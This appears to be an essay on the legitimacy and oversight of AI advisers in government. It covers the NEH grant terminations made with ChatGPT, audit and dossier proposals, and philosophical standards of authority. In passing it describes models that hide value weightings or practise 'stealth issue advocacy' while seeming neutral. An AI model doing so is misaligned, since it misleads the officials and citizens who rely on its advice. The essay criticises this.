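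One model may also advise many bodies at once. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that civil servants' different moral outlooks correct and complement one another. Some will question an instruction or expose wrongdoing where others would comply. A widely used model could reduce that variety. EPA's idea of an adequate margin affects air pollution and NICE's threshold affects medicines, but a weighting hidden in one model could affect decisions in the health, finance and environment ministries at once. Competing models would help, though perhaps only partly, since all of Barmettler's models leaned the same way on the Swiss questionnaire.

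### Testing and replacing an adviser

An AI adviser is far easier to test than an agency's leader. No central banker would answer the tens of thousands of questions that Chupilkin put to one model, and one who tried would remember her earlier answers and try to be consistent. Before relying on a model, a department could run such tests and publish the results.

Caputo sees a further advantage in AI advisers because researchers can examine a model's internal activity but can't inspect a human mind in the same way. Pradhan and colleagues examined Ministral's internal activity, for example. These methods are still new, and outsiders can use them only if the developer releases the model's weights. Each test also applies to only one version of a model, so a good result may mean little after an update.

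A government can replace a model without a legal fight, which is useful if the model gives bad advice, whereas President Trump's dismissal of two FTC commissioners led to *Trump v. Slaughter*. But a government can just as easily drop a model for giving good but unwelcome advice, which protection from dismissal is meant to prevent.

The threat of dismissal also works differently. Schmitz and Bryson argue that a bureaucracy can hold its staff responsible because people care about their jobs, income and freedom, and change their behavior to avoid penalties. A model has no career to protect. Its developer can lose a contract, which may make the developer more careful but also gives it a reason to please the buyer, who may not want what the public wants.

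### When advice becomes the decision

A recent American case shows how little may separate an AI's advice from a decision. In early April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars and cultural organizations, canceled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. It was the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history, according to the federal court ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). The NEH's chair signed the termination notices, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports.

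The chair had not really made the choice. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had given ChatGPT cursory descriptions of the grants and asked whether each one related to DEI. ChatGPT answered with a short explanation for each. SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected* quotes the court's finding that there was no "meaningful review of whether that rationale made sense".

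The government argued that if the grants had been sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected that argument in May 2026 because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She held that the grant terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them, and she permanently barred the government from enforcing them.

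DOGE officials made the main value choice themselves when they decided to cut grants connected with DEI. But "related to DEI" is a vague phrase, and ChatGPT's interpretation of it determined which projects lost their funding. In practice, the officials delegated that decision to ChatGPT, even though a human signed every notice. The grant recipients could challenge it because they had suffered a definite loss and because DOGE staff had to testify about how they used ChatGPT. People who lose out because a chatbot left an option out of a Cabinet paper would have neither advantage.

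Scholars disagree about whether the law should keep treating AI as an instrument. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose treating some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that AI now exercises power of its own, while the standards for delegation, giving reasons and court review still assume a human official. They don't claim that AI is a person. Schmitz and Bryson hold that responsibility can stay with humans. When responsibility disappears into an "ethics sink", they blame the people who designed the institution and the technology. They would allow AI into a bureaucracy only if someone is clearly accountable for each decision, staff can verify that the system works, and it doesn't damage the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its ability to look after the public's long-term interests.

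For a single decision, Schmitz and Bryson seem right, because an official who could name the AI as a separate actor would have the excuse that McMahon refused to accept. The other view is stronger when one model influences hundreds of decisions across a government, since no official chose the combined effect.

### Failure by success

DOGE's officials did not try to check ChatGPT's answers properly, but even a department that intends to check its system can gradually lose the ability to do so. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) explains this by treating government AI as delegation. It uses principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) who knows more and is hard to supervise. The theory normally assumes that agents pursue their own interests. An AI system may have none, but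 its output can still depart from the government's goals because of biased training data, errors or a badly defined objective.

Wuttke and colleagues identify three tensions in delegating government tasks to AI: whether officials and citizens can understand how the system reaches its results (assessability), whether the government could still take the task back (dependency), and whether people can effectively challenge the outcome (contestability). They call the likely course of events "failure by success", because early gains in speed and cost encourage wider use before these problems become obvious.

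One of their invented scenarios, about a tax office, shows the steps. An AI system checks tax returns quickly and cheaply, so the office lays off many of its auditors. The formal rule that a human decides never changes, and a human must still sign each assessment, but the remaining staff receive so many that they approve most without reading them. Because there are too few auditors to handle objections, the AI reviews those first as well, and a taxpayer can reach a human only by going to court. In another version, the system makes systematic errors with self-employed people, and nobody left in the office has the expertise to find the cause.

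The scenario is fictional, but some of its conditions exist. Caputo notes that the US government has been cutting its expert workforce as its agencies adopt AI. That leaves fewer experts to check the AI's advice, though it does not prove that any reviewer now approves it without scrutiny.

To see how citizens would react, Wuttke and colleagues showed 1,198 people in the UK three short descriptions of government work, on tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. Each description was randomly one of five versions. One had humans doing the work, with the usual delays and inconsistencies. Another had AI doing it faster and more cheaply. The other three added a paragraph about dependency, contestability or assessability to the favorable description of AI. After each one, people rated their trust in government and their sense that control was slipping away, on scales from 1 to 7:

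| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and weak contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and weak assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The benefits raised trust by half a point, but people felt less in control even when they read nothing bad about the AI. When they read about any of the three problems, trust fell below its level under human administration, and between 66 and 71 percent wanted the government to use less AI. For welfare alone, the falls in trust caused by dependency and weak contestability were too small to rule out chance.

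The rise in trust may partly reflect the wording of the questions. One of the two trust items asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and the favorable version had just described AI as quick. The three critical paragraphs also used strong language. The tax version ended by calling the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", which is unlikely to raise trust in a government. No version described a human agency that nobody could understand or challenge, so the experiment cannot separate the reaction to AI from the reaction to unaccountable power in general. The backlash against the troika suggests that unaccountable power matters a good deal.

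Participants in the experiment also read about the passage of time in a paragraph of text instead of experiencing it. The experiment shows that people dislike these problems when somebody points them out, but a real government might never do so, and citizens may not notice a dependency until the system fails. All three cases also involved decisions about individuals, and someone with a wrong tax bill at least knows that she has something to contest.

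### What administrative lawyers propose

Administrative law, the body of rules that governs agencies, developed largely because legislatures and courts had to control experts who knew more than they did. Caputo draws on it to recommend public participation in AI governance, besides limited purposes and true reasons. US agencies, for example, invite comments on a proposed rule and must answer them. He would also bar the delegation of some matters, or allow it only with close human instruction and oversight, and suggests that military use of autonomous AI is one of them. He admits that the comparison is preliminary and that administrative law does not fit every problem AI raises.

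In his 2026 article, Caputo turns the lessons into three detailed proposals for American agencies that use AI. The first is a "Model and System Dossier". An agency that relied on an AI system to write a rule or decide cases would have to document what the system does, what data it uses, how well it performs for different groups, how it fails under stress, who is responsible for it and what its vendor keeps secret. The dossier would also record whether human reviewers really use their discretion. It would become part of the official record of the decision, so opponents could challenge any gaps in court. A dossier on the NEH terminations would have had to include the prompt about DEI and a statement that nobody had properly reviewed the answers.

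He next proposes that the agency be required to announce any model update that significantly changes the outcomes, the factors behind them or the effects on particular groups, and to explain its likely impact. A change of basic design could also trigger this requirement. Suppose a health ministry's AI adviser has implicitly counted a healthy year for the poorest the same as anyone else's, and after an update counts it double. The program it recommends would switch from A to B, although no minister or law had changed. The ministry could catch this by asking the same set of questions before and after each update, provided its contract required the developer to give notice of updates.

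Caputo expects an objection based on *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision that stops courts from demanding more procedure than the law requires when an agency changes how it interprets a rule. He answers that an update which alters the standard an agency applies effectively amends the rule, so the existing procedure for amendments should apply. Minor updates would need only an entry in the dossier's change log.

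Finally, he wants courts to practice "deference to audit". Judges would ask whether an agency had put its AI system through a defined set of tests and obtained independent confirmation, instead of trusting the agency's expertise as they did under *Chevron*. If it had, they would presume the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit had missed.

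Much depends on who audits the systems. Caputo suggests units inside agencies, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and a central reviewer for the most important systems, perhaps at OMB. But OMB answers to the president and wrote the guidance on "ideological neutrality", so its audits could enforce a political view of what a sound model is. The GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress, seems the safer choice, particularly since the *Slaughter* opinion left room for independent bodies that help Congress with its own work.

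Caputo says his plan would fail unless checking AI systems becomes cheaper relative to the complexity of what they do. If audit costs rise as fast as that complexity, the dossier will add to the paperwork that already slows agencies down. He expects checking to become cheaper because an agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions and automate much of it. To detect automation bias, he would monitor how often officials overrule a system and whether they approve its recommendations faster than anyone could read them.

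Audits are much better at finding errors than at finding value choices. Caputo recognizes that agencies may use AI to present political judgments as neutral, which he calls "value laundering", and he would make them record how they set weights and acceptable error rates. That works for a formula like Ofqual's, but a chatbot may have no written weight to record, so the agency would have to estimate one through repeated testing, as Chupilkin did. Deference to audits could also encourage agencies to class disputed weightings as technical, if courts review the technical parts of a decision less strictly. Judges could prevent this by refusing to extend the presumption to any weight that reflects a choice between groups of people or competing goals.

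The proposals also apply only when an agency relies on AI to make a rule or decide a case, because those actions already leave a record that a court can examine. They would not have required a dossier for President Lee's exchange with Gemini or the German digital minister's daily sessions with Claude.

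## Which standards of legitimacy should limit AI authority?

How much influence an AI system should have over an agency's decisions depends on what gives anyone the right to exercise public power. A complete record of how the agency used the system doesn't answer that question. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, distinguishes what ends power serves, how people exercise it, and who holds it. He thinks very good results can sometimes outweigh a bad procedure or the lack of a right to decide, but that people governed this way still have a complaint.

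Advice raises the same questions as decisions. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or beliefs when they cannot do the same in return. A chatbot that leaves program C off a health minister's list has shaped her options and, through her, those of patients.

### Good results

People often follow experts because they do better that way. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built a theory of authority on this idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calling it the service conception because authorities exist to serve the people they direct. Those people already have reasons to do certain things, such as avoid unsafe drugs. An authority normally earns the right to direct them if they act on those reasons more successfully by following it than by deciding for themselves. Its instruction then replaces their own weighing of the reasons.

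An official can gain from an AI system's greater accuracy only if its answer replaces her own weighing of the reasons. Suppose she judges 70 percent of yes-or-no cases correctly and the system judges 85 percent correctly. If she follows the system only when she agrees with it, she always ends up with her own answer and is right 70 percent of the time. To do better, she must sometimes accept an answer she thinks is wrong.

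*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) interprets Raz as describing one structure of authority that parents, governments and experts share, so his test can also apply to an AI adviser. The test grants authority only case by case. In Raz's example, an expert pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to the government about drug safety. An AI system could likewise have authority over flood forecasts but none over what to protect first. Raz later added that on some matters it is better for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Most people would include choosing a spouse among these matters, and a political community might include how much priority to give its poorest members.

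Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, would go much further and let AI make policy. He argues that politics should first settle a society's fundamental values and judge policies by them, that governments should carry out the policies that score best, and that AI is better than people at finding those policies in some complex areas. He accepts that AI could not yet do this on a large scale, and asks readers to imagine a "magical decision box" that nobody understands but that reliably outperforms human experts at reaching the goals people give it.

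Sætra answers the objection that using the box would cause people to lose their say by arguing that ordinary citizens might find it easier to join a debate confined to fundamental values. He answers the objection that nobody could understand the box by arguing that politicians do not follow their economists' reasoning either and judge a tax system by its effects. He would require that people be able to override the system or stop using it, and that a democratic process keep control of the goals.

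Sætra's argument is weakest where it separates goals from policies. A society can agree that it values health and fairness and still not know how much a healthy year for the poorest should count. If citizens settle only the fundamental values, the AI has to choose that weight and thousands like it. Sætra concedes that technical issues are also political. His best reply is that people can help set the weights. He cites a food donation service whose users and staff helped design the algorithm that allocated deliveries. The resulting service was more efficient and seemed fairer to them. But a food charity has far fewer goals to balance than a health ministry.

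Legitimate AI authority requires good results, since nobody should follow an adviser that does worse than they would alone, but good results are not enough.

### Authorization by citizens

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) rejects the view that competence alone gives anyone a right to govern. He discusses Google and Apple, whose design for contact-tracing apps during the coronavirus pandemic weighed privacy against public health. The companies may have balanced the two well, but no public had given them the authority to do so.

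Lazar bases this standard on three democratic values. When one person has power over others, they risk wrongful interference, stand below that person, and do not govern themselves. Democratic authorization reduces all three problems because the people can limit the power and take it back. He compares it to consent, which makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. A person can withdraw her consent, and it is doubtful if she does not know what she is agreeing to. A public's authorization of a system it knows nothing about is doubtful for the same reason.

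By this standard, an AI system may advise an official who lawfully holds a power and actually exercises it. A system or developer whose advice settles decisions in practice needs its own authorization.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that governments mostly use AI where they already coerce people, so using it creates no new need for authorization. A benefits office can refuse a claim whether it uses a form or an algorithm. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, reply that a change in who holds power, or in the kind of power they hold, creates a new relationship that needs justifying. Their example is COMPAS, a program that American judges use to help decide who stays in jail before trial. Northpointe, the company that built it, gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state.

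Stone and Mittelstadt also accept that someone using an existing lawful power does not need new permission. That seems right for a minister who reads a chatbot's answer and judges it herself, but less so when one model advises a whole government. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* explains how small effects add up. If a system moved each voter in an evenly divided country by a fraction of a percent, it would have a great deal of power over the election despite having little over any one voter.

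In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) proposes a way for citizens to authorize a model's values. Anthropic trains Claude on principles the company wrote, and Abiri objects that a private firm is making political choices on the public's behalf. He would have citizens draft the principles through hearings and assemblies, and would require developers to train all frontier models in the country on them. This would give the public a say over a model's general character but little control over particular pieces of advice, since citizens who agreed that a model should "respect fairness" would still not have decided how much weight fairness should get against other goals. Abiri himself says that published principles do not reveal how a model reached a given answer. A legislature could do something narrower by listing the tasks for which officials may rely on AI.

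### Reasons the public can check

Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of its choices. The next day, a stranger claiming to be a constable orders a resident to pick up a wrapper. Even if the stranger is telling the truth, the resident has no reason to obey, because she cannot check his claim. Lazar concludes that authority depends on publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to work out whether those who govern have the right to do so and are following the rules.

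He argues that officials owe explanations to the whole political community, not just to the person whose case they decided. They don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to when asked. When individual decisions matter little but have a large combined effect, he would look at the whole system.

A stricter version of the standard applies to officials who carry out laws. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people must be able to see that the state treats them as equals, because they disagree about justice, make mistakes and lean toward their own interests. On this view, officials should serve the lawmakers' aims, base their decisions on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and make those reasons available. A machine-learning prediction can easily fail this test. If a claimant resembles people who failed to qualify in the past, that is a statistical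 reason to expect her to fail too, but the law does not let an official refuse her on that ground.

Human supervision may not fix this. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher distinguishes systems whose reasoning people can put into words from systems that rely on factors too complex to explain. An official who supervises the second kind has the formal power to overrule it but little basis for doing so.

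*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes how Danaher uses this point. It argues that opacity is not wrong in itself and makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. It adds that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. This may be a serious problem for a theory of government by machines, but it matters less for advice, because the official who acts on the advice has duties, including the duty to give reasons.

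*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes a sociological approach, in which people recognize authority when governing appears reasoned, authored and answerable. This describes public acceptance well, but a chatbot can produce fluent reasons for almost anything, so it can easily make a decision appear reasoned. A useful publicity standard therefore has to require more than an explanation. Officials should publish the question they asked the chatbot, the answer they got, and the reasons they are willing to defend as their own.

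### Acceptability to every qualified point of view

The American philosopher David Estlund asks why the wisest people should not rule. Danaher sets out the argument that Estlund wants to defeat. According to this argument, some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and some people are better at recognizing those outcomes, so decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people make them.

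Estlund rejects the conclusion even if the rest of the argument is true, because being right does not by itself give a person authority over others. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he holds that authority needs a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which excludes crazy or vicious views. Any proposal about who is wise will be doubted from some qualified point of view. For example, university graduates may know more on average, but a reasonable person can suspect that they share biases that cancel the benefit.

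Danaher extends the argument to algorithms. He calls a system of government an algocracy when algorithms structure and limit how people take part in it. Governments may favor such systems because they seem better at finding good outcomes, the same reason given for favoring the wise. Danaher fears that citizens would no longer be able to take part in public decisions or understand them.

People can test an algorithm, which gives it one advantage over a philosopher-king. If a flood model has beaten human forecasters for ten years, a skeptic can examine the record, and eventually further doubt becomes unreasonable. Nobody can build a similar record for how much weight to give the poorest, because there is no known correct answer to check against. Under Estlund's standard, AI can therefore have authority only over questions with a test that all reasonable sides accept.

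Critics of Estlund's requirement that authority be acceptable to all qualified views ask who decides which views are qualified. If the definition is broad, no authority will be acceptable to everyone, and if it is narrow, whoever sets it can exclude her opponents. Estlund answers that the requirement must itself be acceptable to everyone it counts as qualified. That rules out some self-serving definitions but will not satisfy anyone it excludes. Critics also object that reasonable people doubt majority rule too. Estlund replies that democracy does not ask anyone to accept that a particular group is wiser, and that it tends to make better decisions than choosing at random.

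Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that such theories can answer many of the questions automated systems raise. The standard is probably most useful as a warning sign. If competent people still disagree about an AI's answer after seeing the evidence, an official should not present the answer as settled.

### The power to challenge a decision

All these standards put some pressure on officials to keep decisions close to elected politicians. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues for moving some decisions further away, starting from the principle that nobody should judge their own cause. Politicians who draw the boundaries of their own districts break this principle, so many countries use electoral commissions. Politicians also have a stake when public money could go to a marginal seat, and Pettit suggests that an independent commission should review such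 spending.

Elections can also distort decisions less directly. After one horrific crime by an offender who received a light sentence, a candidate can win votes by promising harsher sentences, even if the lenient system produces less crime. A few people who would live next to a new prison or airport will organize against it, while the many who would benefit a little stay quiet. For such disputes, Pettit recommends a deliberative poll, in which perhaps 300 randomly chosen citizens study a question together before giving their opinions.

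Whether giving power to unelected bodies is democratic depends on what democracy is for. If it exists to carry out the people's collective will, any such transfer weakens it. Pettit thinks it exists to make government act on considerations that people accept as relevant in public debate. Elections help by bringing forward policies that those considerations support, but they are less good at stopping policies that serve only a majority or well-connected insiders. To stop those policies, citizens need to act like newspaper editors, who don't write the articles but can reject them or demand changes. Writers also take more care when they know an editor will read their work.

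Pettit's standard allows a government to delegate a decision if the people affected can challenge it before an independent body with a real prospect of success. But they cannot challenge AI advice that stays hidden in a minister's chat history, even if a court could review the decision that followed.

Pettit's example of a sentencing commission shows a risk in the approach. The commission would judge changes by their "aggregate benefits and costs to the community". That instruction excludes from the start the view that criminals deserve punishment whatever the consequences. Pettit could reply that the commission would include representatives of public opinion as well as experts, and that parliament would keep ultimate control. These safeguards help only if parliament reviews the instruction as well as the results.

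Markell (2008), in *The Insufficiency of Non-Domination*, criticizes the ideal of freedom behind Pettit's work. That ideal protects people from control by others, but Markell argues that they also have an interest in being involved in what happens. Even a perfect appeals system could leave citizens reacting to choices that others always make first. Public consultation and deliberative polls answer part of this criticism because they involve people before the decision.

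### Sorting decisions by type

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former Bank of England official, turns these ideas into principles for delegation that a legislature could apply. He argues that lawmakers should insulate an agency from politics only if society's preferences are reasonably settled, lawmakers can state a goal whose achievement the public can monitor, the agency has tools that work, and politicians would have trouble keeping an important promise themselves. The agency should not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values.

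Tucker does not think the need for expertise alone justifies insulating decisions from politics, so his principles allow AI advisers but give no reason to let them make the decisions. Almost every regulator affects distribution, but Tucker's test concerns only big distributive choices. Deciding where the limits lie takes judgment, which he would leave to elected lawmakers, whom voters can remove.

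Caputo sorts the work of American agencies into three types:

- **Routine cases.** Officials apply fairly definite criteria to many individuals, for example to decide whether a medical condition meets the legal definition of disability. Caputo thinks AI could improve this work a good deal. Agencies could measure error and bias by checking samples of decisions, and could give each applicant a personal explanation.
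- **Technical rules.** Air-quality standards and drug approvals combine science, economics and policy in records that judges struggle to assess. AI could summarize the evidence and make expert judgment easier to audit, but could not remove the scientific uncertainty.
- **Value-laden trade-offs.** Reasonable people disagree about how to balance emissions against production, or privacy against security, even when they agree on the science. Caputo sees the greatest danger of value laundering here, because an AI system can seem to have resolved the trade-off.

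American courts already apply a rough version of the last distinction. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked a plan to cut power plants' emissions by shifting electricity generation to cleaner sources, because Congress had not clearly authorized such an important step. Caputo notes the drawback that Congress often cannot agree on any new law.

Caputo's types are a sensible guide to where problems may arise, but they overlap. His description of technical rules includes deciding how much cost a given reduction in risk justifies, which is a value choice. The types would still be useful if an agency could split each decision into a factual part for the AI and a value part for people, but a well-known argument in the philosophy of science suggests that it cannot do this cleanly.

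### How much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that we would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

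Consider a disability claim. Let p be the probability that the claimant is entitled to benefits, R the harm of refusing someone who is entitled, and M the harm of paying someone who is not. Refusing her has an expected harm of p × R, and paying her has an expected harm of (1 − p) × M. Paying is better when

p > M / (M + R)

If wrongly paying a claim and wrongly refusing one are equally bad, the office should pay when the probability that the claimant is eligible is above 50 percent. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, it should pay when the probability is above 20 percent. A claimant with a 35 percent probability would be refused under the first judgment and paid under the second, on the same evidence. An AI's report of "not eligible" therefore depends on a judgment about how bad each mistake is.

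One solution, suggested by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in 1956, is for the expert to give only the probability and leave the cut-off to someone else. This is good advice for AI systems, and officials who followed it would avoid many hidden thresholds. But Rudner had already argued that the expert must still decide that the evidence supports 35 percent and not, say, 45.

Heather Douglas strengthened the argument in 2000 with research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumors. Counting an ambiguous slide as a tumor could lead to needless regulation, while counting it as healthy could mean missing a danger. The pathologists had to make this choice before anyone could calculate a probability. Similar choices arise when an AI system leaves a weak study out of a research summary.

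The rule that experts or machines supply the facts and the public supplies the values cannot be exact, but this does not make every fact political. If all the reasonable ways of handling doubtful evidence lead to the same decision, as they do in many cases, an official can safely treat the question as technical. If they lead to different decisions, somebody accountable should choose which mistake to risk more. Legal systems make this choice openly. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because society regards convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one, while most civil cases need only a balance of probabilities.

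### Three decisions

The standards lead to different answers for a disability claim, the American soot limit and the closure of a hospital. The table shows the most an AI system could do under each standard.

| Standard | Disability claim | Soot limit | Hospital closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | Decide, if it makes fewer mistakes than officials | Estimate deaths at each level | Estimate effects, until somebody sets the weights |
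| Authorization | Decide, if a law allows it | Advise the agency that Congress chose | Advise whoever lawfully decides |
| Publicity | Decide, if it gives the real legal grounds | Advise, if EPA can defend the number itself | Advise, if the question and answer are public |
| Acceptability | Decide, if its record would convince a reasonable doubter | Estimate, and report where experts differ | Estimate, and report where experts differ |
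| Contestability | Decide, if a person will reconsider the case | Advise, if the advice is on the record | Advise, if residents see the advice in time to object |

The disability claim is the easiest case for AI because a legislature has already set the criteria. Every standard permits a large role for AI under some condition. The UAE's decree-law on AI similarly reserves only discretionary powers for people.

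The standards conflict if the system is more accurate than officials but its decisions cannot be explained. Raz's test alone would favor using it, because claimants as a group would get more of what the law promises them. The publicity standard would not, since a refused claimant could not see whether the office had applied the law to her. Lazar would sometimes accept an explanation of the system as a whole, but he says the right level of explanation depends partly on the stakes for the individual, and losing an income is serious. A good compromise is to let the system approve claims and send every likely refusal to a person, who must find legal grounds for refusing. Wrongful approvals would cost money, and the legislature should say how many it will tolerate, because that choice sets M and R.

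The soot limit is a harder case, though it looks technical. It meets part of Tucker's test because Congress gave EPA a goal and instruments can monitor soot in the air. By requiring an "adequate margin of safety," Congress also made setting the limit too loosely the worse mistake. It did not say how much worse, so an AI system that recommended 9 micrograms would have to decide that itself.

Under the results standard, EPA could rely on an AI's estimate of deaths if the system had a better record than human scientists. Under Douglas's argument, EPA should be more cautious, asking for estimates under each defensible assumption and choosing the level itself. Pettit's argument supports leaving that choice to an agency somewhat independent of politicians, since a few power companies bear much of the cost while millions of people each gain a little. This is compatible with Lazar's standard as long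 as Congress authorized the agency and can change its mandate.

The standards diverge most when a government considers closing the smaller of two hospitals. Suppose closure would prevent 30 deaths a year because the remaining surgeons would treat more patients and become more skilled, but longer ambulance journeys would cause 10 additional deaths a year in a poor rural district. An adviser that counts lives equally would recommend closure, which would save a net 20 lives a year. Anyone who gives a death in the rural district more than three times the weight of a death elsewhere would keep the hospital open. Some residents would reject weights altogether and say that everyone is entitled to emergency care within reach.

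Sætra could treat the closure as a technical step toward a goal voters had already approved. But that defines the goal too broadly, because people who voted for "better health care" did not vote for this trade. Caputo would call the closure value-laden, and it fails Tucker's test because it takes from one group to give to another.

The main dispute is between Pettit and those who would leave the decision to elected politicians. A government might keep a hospital open because it is in a marginal seat and close one in a safe seat where need is greater. An AI system without access to election results would at least avoid that fault. This, rather than the system's wisdom, is the best reason to give its advice real weight. But a government can get the same protection from an independent commission, or from a poll of citizens who have heard from both the rural district and the surgeons.

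A commission could satisfy both sides if parliament created it, told it which considerations to weigh and kept the power to overrule it. AI could give the commission estimates of deaths and journey times, published before the hearings. AI should not replace the commission, because residents can question commissioners in public and make them defend the weight they gave to the rural deaths. A minister who dislikes the commission's answer also cannot get a different one by rewording the question.

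## Can AI advice make value choices easier to see?

The hospital commission could use AI to estimate deaths and journey times, and also ask it which judgment the decision depends on and publish the answer, so that residents can argue about that judgment. This would repoliticize a choice that the commission might otherwise have settled through a technical report, with little public debate.

People have made value choices easier to see without AI, but slowly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed how it allocates donated kidneys. The old system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored medical urgency. In a process that took 20 years and included public consultations, experts,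 patients and advocates agreed on a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised. Optimists hope AI can make this kind of scrutiny much faster.

### Advocates and honest brokers

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, described four roles for experts in his book *The Honest Broker*. A review in American Scientist repeats his example of a visitor who asks where to eat. A "pure scientist" describes a healthy diet. A "science arbiter" answers whatever questions the visitor has, like a hotel concierge. An "issue advocate" steers her toward a favorite restaurant, and an "honest broker" gives her information about all the restaurants.

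Adler (2007), in *Devaluing Science*, quotes Pielke's definition of honest brokering as "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice". The decision-maker then narrows the choice according to her own values. Pielke considers advocates essential to democracy, but he objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy. Scientists who practice it present themselves as neutral while using their authority to promote a cause, as Pielke (2007) explains in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. A chatbot that calls one health program "most effective" can also promote a cause while appearing neutral, even if nobody intended it.

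The right role depends on the decision. When a tornado is approaching, people share a goal and need a quick answer, but they don't share a goal when setting a national abortion policy. In an online introduction to the framework, Pielke adds that one person can rarely act as an honest broker on a heated question, because everybody has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he recommends committees. An AI system can draw on far more material than one expert, but relying on a single model still means relying on a single set of biases.

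### Finding the assumptions in a technical record

Caputo hopes AI can help outsiders see what an agency has chosen. When a decision depends on values, he wants AI to identify the trade-offs, winners and losers, and leave the decision to people.

Few outsiders have time to read a long technical record, which shields its assumptions from challenge. Under Caputo's proposals, a congressional aide or a judge could ask an AI system in plain language which assumptions drive a cost estimate or which alternatives the agency considered. Citizens would get a plain explanation of each proposed rule, with citations to the underlying documents, and a chatbot to help them set out what they dispute and what they would prefer. The agency could then group the comments by issue. It would treat form letters as a sign of public feeling but not as independent evidence.

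He would also have AI show how the result of a cost-benefit analysis changes under different assumptions. One of these is the discount rate, which analysts use to compare future benefits with present costs. If r is the discount rate, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth this much today:

B / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a rule costs $100 million now and will prevent harm worth $300 million in 30 years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the benefit is worth $166 million today, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test. At 7 percent, the benefit is worth $39 million and the rule fails. The break-even rate is about 3.7 percent. Evidence about interest rates can inform the choice of rate, but the choice also depends on a judgment about how much people living now owe to people living in 30 years.

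The same exercise can show that an assumption hardly matters. Under EPA's highest estimate of deaths avoided, the soot limit would pass a cost-benefit test even at a fiftieth of the agency's standard value of a statistical life. A legislator who opposes the limit would gain little by disputing that value. She would have to dispute the estimate of deaths avoided or object to who pays, and the second is a value choice she could defend openly.

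Agencies would control the systems that explain their own proposals, and Caputo warns that they could use these systems for propaganda. An agency could emphasize benefits and describe alternatives unfairly without saying anything false. He would require agencies to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, and would let people sue over unbalanced explanations. He also suggests that the White House office that reviews regulations, or an independent body, could check samples of the explanations. As with audits, the independent body seems the safer choice.

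### A page of options

An official who followed these ideas in the hospital case would ask for several options and what each would do to whom. Suppose the AI system added one that neither side had raised, which was to close the smaller hospital and station more ambulances in the rural district. The advice might include this table:

| Option | Deaths prevented by closure | Extra rural deaths | Extra cost | Who loses |
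|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both hospitals | 0 | 0 | None | Patients who would have survived with more practiced surgeons |
| Close the smaller one | 30 a year | 10 a year | None | Rural residents |
| Close it and add ambulances | 30 a year | 4 a year | £5 million a year | Rural residents, and whoever would otherwise have received the money |

The advice can state the weight at which the ranking changes, as with the break-even weight of 1.5 in the health example. For simple closure, the ranking changes at a weight of three on rural deaths. With the extra ambulances, that weight rises to 30/4, or 7.5, before counting the cost of the ambulances. Some opponents of closure might accept it with the ambulances included. But the ambulances would prevent six deaths for £5 million, or about £833,000 each, and somebody has to judge whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The page should also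 include the view of residents who reject such weights altogether.

The page should also disclose whether the model tends to favor or oppose the closure regardless of who is asking. Staff could test this by asking it many times, sometimes writing as a supporter and sometimes as an opponent, much as Pradhan and colleagues did in their experiment.

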